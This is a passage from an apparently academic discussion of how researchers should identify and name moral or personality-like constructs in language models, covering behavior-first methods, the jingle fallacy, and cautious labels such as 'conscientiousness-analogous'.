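Both readings start from human psychology. Researchers could instead start from models, find out which of their behaviors vary together and change together under intervention, and only then decide what the parts are. Lin points out that if a human questionnaire doesn't show its usual factors in a model, the method may be unsuitable, so the result doesn't prove that the attribute is absent. One alternative he recommends is to derive the structure from text that models write freely. This approach could find a part that no psychologist would have looked for, such as a tendency to treat a problem as serious only if it resembles the harmful requests in post-training.

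Data alone can't show that such a part is a moral component. Models differ in many non-moral ways, such as how long their answers are and how often they use lists. To pick out the moral differences, a researcher needs some idea of what a moral component does, which means relying on the functional reading. Parts found in this way may also be short-lived. If a cluster exists because several developers used similar training data in 2025, it may not appear in the models they release two years later.

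Naming the parts can also mislead, because people may assume that two things are the same when they share a name. Psychologists call this the jingle fallacy. The word "altruism" caused this confusion for decades because many biologists used it for behavior with certain evolutionary effects and most philosophers used it for a kind of motive, often without noticing the difference. Stich reports that most researchers now specify which they mean. The same mistake can arise when comparing two language models, because their activations may be arranged similarly even if they respond to different properties of the text.

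Lin suggests three levels of caution in naming constructs. By default, researchers should name a construct after the behavior they measured. They can use a label such as "conscientiousness-analogous" if they argue explicitly that the construct shares something with the human trait. In a model, the shared part might be organized answers and careful attention to instructions, since it can't be an effort of self-discipline. Researchers should use the human word alone only when they have demonstrated that the measurements are equivalent.

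Equivalent measurements wouldn't satisfy the human-kind theorist, who cares about the mechanism as well as the scores. But the default level would already prevent some harm. If a developer advertises a model that "flags inconsistent entries in medical records", a hospital knows roughly what it is buying. If the developer calls the same ability "moral sensitivity", the hospital may also expect the model to notice when a patient is too frightened to refuse a treatment.
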